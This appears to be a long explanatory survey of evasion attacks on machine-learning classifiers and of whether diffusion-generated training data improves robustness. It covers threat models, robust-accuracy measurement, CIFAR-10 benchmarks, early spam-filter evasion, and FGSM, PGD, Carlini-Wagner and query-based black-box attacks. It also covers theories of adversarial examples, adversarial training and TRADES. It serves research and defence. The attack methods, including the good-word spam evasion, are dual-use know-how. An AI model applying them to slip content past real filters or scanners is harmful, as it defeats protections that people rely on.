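# Evasion Attacks on Machine-Learning Classifiers and Whether Synthetic Training Data Makes Them More Robust

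## What an evasion attack is and how resistance to it is measured

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning classifier give the wrong label. A spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through, or a malware author pads a program until the scanner passes it as harmless. With images, the change can be too small for a person to see. For the image classifiers that now resist evasion best, much of the training data came from a generative model. Whether such synthetic data makes a classifier harder to evade depends a good deal on how the defender uses it.

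### Classifiers, evasion and poisoning

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. Training sets the classifier's parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to compute the scores. A formula called the loss turns the scores for each training example into a single number, which is low when the correct class scores high. The training program then shifts the parameters, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

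Every possible image can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. A trained classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary. Low loss on the training examples means that most of them lie on the correct side of the boundary, but they may still be very close to it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately pushed across the boundary without changing its true label, such as a picture that the classifier labels a dog although any person still sees a cat.

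An evasion attack happens after training, when the classifier is finished and the attacker controls only its input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training itself, for instance by slipping altered examples into the data. In an evasion attack, the defender still controls the training data and can hope to make the classifier more robust by choosing that data better.

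Evasion also happens outside laboratories, often by crude means. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of them seems to have used the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

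### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the classifier is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

Depending on the application, an attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants the classifier to label a malicious program as benign and has no use for a benign program being labeled malicious.

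A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and can calculate exactly how each small change to the input would change the loss. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the results, which may be full scores or just the final label. Black-box attacks are still practical. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and an attacker can also train a substitute classifier, attack it with full knowledge, and use the altered inputs against the real target. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested. Resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to a black-box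 one, but not the reverse.

The attacker's capabilities need a limit, because someone who may change an image without restriction can simply replace the cat with a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): the attacker may add a change δ to the input as long as the size of δ is at most ε. Two measures of size dominate the research:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

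The L-infinity norm, on the left, is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change.

The most common budget for small images is an L-infinity norm of 8/255. A digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and researchers divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each original number by up to 8. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 192 to 208. Each shift is at most about 3% of the full range, but the attacker may shift every pixel at once and choose the direction separately for each number, so thousands of small changes can all move the loss in the same direction.

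Under the customary L2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change one number by half its range or change all 3,072 numbers in a small image by about 2.3 steps out of 255 each. Changing all 3,072 by 8/255 would give an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the limit. Robust accuracies under the two limits are therefore not comparable.

These limits are mathematically convenient but describe real attackers less well. The cropping and blurring in the phishing case would exceed any such limit, and a malware author can alter a file as much as they like, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but still defend testing within the limits, because a classifier that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. However, a classifier that withstands tiny changes may still fail when attackers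 have more freedom.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Researchers normally report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change the budget permits. For a classifier f and n test inputs x with true labels y,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \,\}$$

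Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then alters each of those nine images within the budget and changes the classifier's label for four of them. The classifier still labels five of the ten correctly, so its measured robust accuracy is 50%. The image it originally got wrong also counts as a failure, because leaving an image unchanged is within the budget. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy.

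If a stronger attack causes the classifier to misclassify one of the five inputs that survived the first attack, measured robust accuracy drops from 50% to 40%, although the classifier is unchanged. The earlier 50% was only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that testers can usually measure only an upper bound, because checking every permitted change is computationally intractable even for very simple networks. Testers instead run attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes an input in small steps that raise the loss, and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Certification methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

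To make results comparable, Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard with fixed budgets and a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. On its list for small images at 8/255, a network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Guessing among the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time, but the attacked network does worse because the attacker picks whichever change produces an error. The top entry, trained using 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still gives about 74% as the state of the art.

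The second entry is an example of the ceiling problem. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10%. So a lead of a point or two on this list can come from the choice of attack.

The clean figure matters because making a network robust usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the 98 robust networks on this list with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found the robust ones 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images, on average. Even the ten most robust networks fell almost six points short of the best ordinary classifier of any design, which scored 99.5%.

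### Why so much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10

The small images come from CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. One percentage point of accuracy on the test set corresponds to 100 images.

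Researchers at the University of Toronto developed CIFAR-10 in 2009 to evaluate generative models, according to the UCI dataset repository, and it later became a standard test for classifiers. Of the 186 robust networks that Bunzel took from RobustBench, 118 are entries for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes, and 30 for ImageNet, which has much larger photographs and a budget of 4/255.

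Computing requirements probably explain much of this. Adversarial training, the main countermeasure, generates new attacks on the training images at each step, so every pass over the data takes several times the usual computing. This is practical for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, but harder for ImageNet, where a typical input has about 150,000. CIFAR-10 also has a modest, fixed supply of real images, which makes it convenient for testing how much extra data helps. However, it is a poor proxy for malware detection, and possibly for classifying large photographs.

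### Generated images and how close they come to real ones

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones that resemble them. Until about 2020, the leading kind for images was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models have since become the leading kind in robustness research. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that they could produce high-quality images.

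Their method begins by destroying real images. Over 1,000 steps it mixes more and more random noise into a training image x₀, and the mixture after t steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

In this formula, ϵ is random noise (unrelated to the budget ε), and the factor ᾱ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the final mixture is almost pure noise. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and ϵ.

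To make a new image, the program runs in the other direction. It starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, adds back a little fresh randomness, and repeats this 1,000 times. Only random numbers go in at this stage, so computing time is the only limit on how many pictures it can make. Their variety still depends on what the network learned from its training images.

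An image also needs a label before a classifier can learn from it. Some generators take the desired class as an input, which can then serve as the label. The CIFAR-10 model of Ho and colleagues does not. An already trained classifier can assign pseudo-labels to images from this kind of generator, but they may be wrong.

The usual score for the quality of generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They pass real and generated images through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and record its internal response to each image as a list of numbers. Each group then has a mean response m and a covariance C, which describes how the responses vary together, and the score is the distance between the two groups:

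$$\text{FID} = \|m_{\text{real}}-m_{\text{gen}}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_{\text{real}}+C_{\text{gen}}-2\,(C_{\text{real}}C_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better, and the score is zero when the means and covariances match. When Heusel and colleagues tested the score, it rose steadily as they added noise, blur or black rectangles to pictures, and as they mixed ImageNet pictures into a set of celebrity faces.

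FID depends on which real images the generated ones are compared with. Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 for their CIFAR-10 model against the training set and 5.24 against the test set. FID also does not measure whether each image has the right label or adds anything new, both of which matter for training a classifier. A generator that copied out its training set would get a perfect score of zero against that set.

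### Three uses of generated data

Defenders can use generated data in adversarial training. At each step, the training program creates new attacks on both real and generated images and teaches the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. As *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes, the competitive networks on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training, and the top entry used its 300 million generated images this way. The generator need not be trained on outside data. In the experiments of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the generators for CIFAR-100 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, learned only from the classifier's own training images.

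Ordinary training involves no attacks, and generated images supplement or replace real ones. Here the evidence suggests that synthetic data makes networks less robust, at least when it replaces real images. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that networks trained on synthetic images instead of real ones were "significantly more vulnerable" to white-box attacks with a budget of only 1/255, especially when they had learned from labelled images. However, SynCLR, a network that learned without labels from a large amount of synthetic data, was about as robust as comparable networks trained on real images.

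Generated data can also consist of attacks. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trains a diffusion model on adversarial images so that it produces new images that a classifier mislabels. The paper proposes using these images for adversarial training, particularly for classes with few real examples, such as rare conditions in medical data.

A result for one of these uses of synthetic data can easily fail to hold for another, because each trains the classifier to resist attack in a different way, or not at all. Adversarial training builds resistance by attacking the classifier at each step, and a generated image only adds one more point around which the classifier must keep its label steady. In ordinary training, more images may raise clean accuracy, but the loss does not penalise a boundary that runs very close to them. A classifier can therefore have high clean accuracy and no robustness, like the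 network with 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. Training on ready-made attacks does teach resistance, but those attacks were aimed at an earlier classifier. As the new classifier learns, its boundary moves and the stored attacks may stop being hard for it, while a real attacker can search for new ones.

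## 2004 to 2017: from spam filters to attacks on neural networks

### Spam filters and good words

Spam filters were among the first trained classifiers that people deliberately tried to fool. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one filter could help defeat another. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add.

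This worked because the usual filter of the time, naive Bayes, adds up evidence one word at a time. It compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and the logarithm of that ratio is the word's weight:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold. Words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights, so a spammer can leave the sales pitch alone and add such words until the score drops below the threshold.

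Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the contest between spammer and filter as a game in which each side can gain or lose points. In the simplest version, the spammer loses 1 point for each added word and gains 20 for each spam that gets through, so adding up to about 20 words to a spam is worthwhile. They tested this on a mailing-list collection with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams and all 481 when the spammer could add words. They then built a filter that anticipates the attack. For each incoming message, it computes which spams an optimal spammer would have disguised as that message and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail.

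The recovery depended on the strong assumptions that the spammer knew the original filter perfectly, responded to it in the best possible way, and did not know it had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game never settled. Words that had disguised spam in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer stopped using them, and eventually they looked innocent again.

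A year later, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured what a spammer could do with less knowledge. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained random words. Words that were common in news articles but rare in spam worked much better. They estimated that adding 112 of these words would get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, without the spammer having to send any test messages.

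A spammer who could send test messages needed far fewer words. Lowd and Meek's method starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter's label flips. The message is then right at the decision boundary, so adding a dictionary word to it shows whether that word helps. With a list built from about 62,000 queries, 29 words were enough. A maximum-entropy filter also adds up word weights, but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. Nine words were enough to get past it after about 69,000 queries. This filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, but many of its features had large negative weights, which a spammer could exploit. *Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering any classifier that adds up weights in this way.

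The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter on attacked spam. The attacks that used queries had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks, whether or not the spam carried added words. This is an early case of using generated attacks as training data, but the test favoured the defence, since the test attacks apparently drew on the same word lists as the training attacks. A spammer can look for new words, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster.

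### Following the gradient

These filters give every word a fixed weight, so a spammer who knows the weights knows which words to add. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that attackers can also evade neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers, which many researchers had hoped would be harder to evade because they have no fixed weight for each input. The attacker uses the gradient, which lists how much the classifier's score would change for a small change in each input, to alter a malicious sample in small steps that make it look more benign.

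One of their targets was a malicious-PDF detector that counted keywords in each file. They let the attacker add keywords but not remove any, because removal might break the file. They also added a term that kept the altered file close to typical benign files, since the gradient can otherwise lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the detector's score is unreliable. The attack still worked when the attacker had no access to the detector and instead used the gradient of a substitute trained on similar files.

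In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks for image recognition had a similar weakness. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, and these changes were often invisible to people. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that the altered images also fooled networks with other architectures and networks trained on other data. This is hard to explain by overfitting, because mistakes that came from accidents of one network's training set should not recur in a network trained on different data.

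### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a much cheaper attack, which is easiest to derive for a linear classifier. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the sign of the score determines the label. If the attacker adds a change δ in which no number exceeds ε, the score moves by

$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by moving every input the full ε, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. To lower the score, the attacker moves each input in the opposite direction.

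A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so if the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. An attacker who can change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift the score by 30.72 × 0.031 ≈ 0.96. This would move an image with a score of 0.5 to about −0.46, on the wrong side of the boundary. If all the weights are equally large and each input instead moves up or down by the same amount at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is only about 0.017. The attack shifts the score about 55 times as much because all its changes push it in the same direction.

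The formula also shows why large weights make a filter easier to evade. When Lowd and Meek retrained their maximum-entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words to get past it.

For a neural network, the gradient of the loss L takes the place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method is exact for a linear model but approximate for a network, because a network's gradient changes as the pixel values change.

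### Projected gradient descent

PGD deals with that problem by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Madry and colleagues made it the standard attack in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Change every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
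4. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. Do the same for numbers outside the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. A thorough tester then restarts from other random points and counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

As a formula, with Π for the projection in step 4,

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

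In the training runs of *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, PGD takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Starting from the original image, PGD can therefore raise a red value of 120 to its limit of 128 in four steps. Further upward steps leave it there, but later steps can lower it if the gradient changes sign.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD tests whether a given budget is enough to fool the network. Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2016, searches for the smallest change that is enough. In its L2 version, with Z_j for the network's score for class j and t for the wrong label that the attacker wants, it minimises

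$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\!\Big(\max_{j\ne t} Z_j(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big)$$

The first part is the squared length of the change. The second is positive while any other class scores higher than t, and zero once t scores highest. After that, the search can improve the result only by shrinking the change. The constant c sets the balance between the two parts. If c is too small, the search produces a tiny change that fails, and if c is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore tries several values of c and keeps the shortest change that worked.

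The result can be checked against any limit on the size of the change. If the shortest change found for an image has an L2 length of 0.4, the network fails on that image under the customary limit of 0.5 but may withstand attacks limited to 0.3. The attack takes a lot of computing time because it runs a long optimisation for each value of c.

### Attacks without access to the network

All these attacks need the gradient, which an outsider cannot compute. An outsider can instead train a substitute network, using similar data or inputs that the target has labelled, and rely on attacks against it transferring to the target. The transfer may fail, but it is more likely to succeed if the same change fools several different substitutes.

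The other way is to query the target. If it returns full scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging one input up and down by a small amount h and comparing the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e_i is a change to input i alone. One complete gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, and ten PGD steps take more than 61,000. Later attacks avoid most of these queries by changing many inputs at once in random patterns.

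If the target returns only a label, the attacker can use the boundary attack of 2017. To make a cat pass as a dog, the attacker starts with a picture that the target already labels a dog and blends it towards the cat for as long as the label stays "dog". The attacker then tries small random moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the cat. Lowd and Meek had found their boundary in much the same way, by changing one message into another.

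### Why such inputs exist

Extra training data can help only if it acts on whatever makes networks vulnerable, and researchers disagree about what that is. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly over short distances, even though they are nonlinear as a whole, so thousands of tiny changes can add up as they do in the worked example. If they are right, more images of the usual kind should help little, because the ordinary loss does not include the shift of ε times the summed weights. Extra data should help more if training also includes an attack on each image, because the loss then includes that shift.

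Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by altering random noise until the network reached that confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 independent directions, while real images of a class varied in only 10 to 20.

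A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. Its expected squared distance from a random point is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A picture of a dog would then nearly always be close to an image that the network confidently labels a cat.

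They checked 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, though even the best had about 250. Some of this correlation may come from the method. Every search starts from noise, which varies in all directions, so if a network assigns noise to a class after only a tiny change, the resulting samples will vary almost as much as the noise. The 90% threshold is also much stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about images they classify correctly.

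If the geometric account is right, adding realistic images alone should do little for robustness, because they all lie in the same thin region and leave the network unconstrained elsewhere. Training on attacked images, which lie just outside that region, would constrain the network there. In one of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied, some samples that started as noise came to look like horses, dogs and deer. That network had undergone adversarial training with 50 million generated images, but it also differed from the weaker networks in size and design.

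### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy uses them because they help it predict the label.

To test this, they altered ordinary training images slightly so that a trained network would give each one a particular wrong label. They then saved each image under that wrong label, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled as a cat. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. Its accuracy was far above the 10% expected from guessing. In a stricter version, the wrong label was always the next class in the list, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently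 choose the wrong class. The new network could only have learned the right classes from the small changes, so those changes must have carried real information about the classes.

The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn the same fragile patterns. It predicts that more data of the same kind will not help in ordinary training, because the new images contain those patterns too. Different data might help. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the patterns used by an adversarially trained network, and a new network trained on it in the ordinary way became somewhat robust. Generated images could have a similar effect if the generator did not reproduce the fragile patterns, but nobody designs generators for that, and a very faithful generator would presumably reproduce them.

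### Features that share directions

Since 2025, several papers have located the problem in how networks store information. A network represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It can store more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, then the network reads the strength of feature j as

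$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

On normal images, few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features whose overlaps all change the target in the same direction. If fifty features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and each rise by 0.05, together they add 0.25 to it. This resembles the linear example, with hidden features in place of pixels.

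Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks that packed in more features were easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the packing. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could only use indirect measures. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, and counted the active ones. In the last stage of the network, PGD attacks raised the average count from 126 to 351. They could not vary superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness, so they did not establish how much of the problem superposition causes.

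Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small network using only the overlaps between its features. It pointed in almost the same direction as the attack PGD found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had one dimension for each class, and so didn't need overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The toy networks also provide a possible explanation for why attacks transfer. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

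The results for real image classifiers are weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues narrowed a CIFAR-10 network to two dimensions before its final layer, the overlaps predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, treat the evidence from deep networks as more indirect because it concerns overlaps in the final layer, not features in earlier layers.

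This account need not contradict that of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the new network could learn from the relabelled images because the attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features. The two accounts differ on whether a feature is fragile in itself, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, or becomes fragile because of how the network stores it. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join them using a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented fragile patterns. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. However, the attack was several times larger than the greatest value a weak feature could take, so the weak features were of little use to the network.

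If shared directions are the cause, extra data should help only if it leads the network to store fewer features or arrange them differently. Generated images that copy the correlations in real images would tend to reproduce the same overlaps. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* provides a first test on ImageNet. Adding four million generated images to adversarial training made the network's internal activity easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But generated images also tend to be easier to classify than real ones, so the network may simply have needed fewer features. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with generated images packed the information needed for classification into 11 dimensions instead of 14. Stevinson and colleagues would expect tighter packing to cause more interference,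 yet this network was more robust than the one trained without generated images.

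## 2014 to 2026: countermeasures that held and countermeasures that failed

Researchers have proposed many countermeasures to evasion since 2014, and most failed once someone designed an attack for them. Adversarial training is the main exception. Stronger attacks have lowered its measured robust accuracy by a few percentage points, but have reduced that of many other countermeasures to nearly zero.

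### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues were already training networks on fast-gradient attacks in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

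Here θ stands for the network's parameters. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low, averaged over the data. If the worst loss for an image is low enough, no attack within the budget can change how the network classifies it.

Nobody can solve either part exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates them in turn. For each batch of images, it does the following:

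1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Take several PGD steps that raise the loss, leaving the parameters alone.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Shift the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss.

The network has then changed slightly, so the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch.

Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, which suggested that other gradient attacks would not do much better.

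With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computing as in ordinary training, because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network and the update itself needs one more of each. The network also has to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). The network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Training only on fast-gradient attacks takes less computation, but at the same perturbation budget it produced networks that learned the narrow pattern of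 those attacks and had no resistance to PGD.

### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

The drop from 95.2% to 87.3% raises the question of whether a defender can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The first is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The second is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across it.

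They give an extreme example of how clean accuracy and robust accuracy can conflict. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between two classes in strips of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input is within ε of the next strip, so an attacker with a budget of ε can always change the classifier's answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so its robust accuracy is higher. The example proves only that a conflict is possible, because the true label changes within the budget, and researchers choose budgets for images to avoid this.

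Their training method, TRADES, gives each part of the error its own term in the loss:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output away from its output on the clean image. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the output steady. These are some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

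| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robustness by 18 points. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points and raises robustness by only 6.

The second term does not contain the true label y, so a network can learn steadiness from unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This makes TRADES convenient for training with generated images. However, Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, cites 2025 work showing that TRADES with certain settings can make a network look more robust in tests than it is.

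### What adversarial training achieves without extra data

To judge what generated images add, one needs to know how well adversarial training does without them. Leaderboard entries are a poor guide because they differ in network size, training time and data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, removed these differences. They trained more than twenty methods on the same ResNet-18 for the same 100 passes through the data, allowed no external or synthetic images, and ran everything three times. Some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 are:

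| Training method | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 117 |
| LIET (single-step) | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 43 |
| SSAT (single-step) | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 35 |
| Fast gradient sign | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 33 |

Weight averaging adds six points of robust accuracy and takes one extra minute. The program keeps a running average of the parameters and tests the average instead of the final values. At the decay rate that Pan and Yao used, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five passes through the data. This probably reduces some of the damage from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training. A gain from generated images measured against plain PGD training may therefore include some improvement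 that averaging alone would have produced.

Single-step methods use one gradient step per attack to save computing time. They are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to stronger attacks suddenly drops to almost nothing during training while clean accuracy stays high. ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25 points across its three runs, as would be expected if a run had collapsed. LIET avoided this problem and came within half a point of PGD training with weight averaging in little more than a third of the time. Pan and Yao say they used weight averaging for every method but list PGD training both with and without it, so the averaged version is probably the right comparison for LIET.

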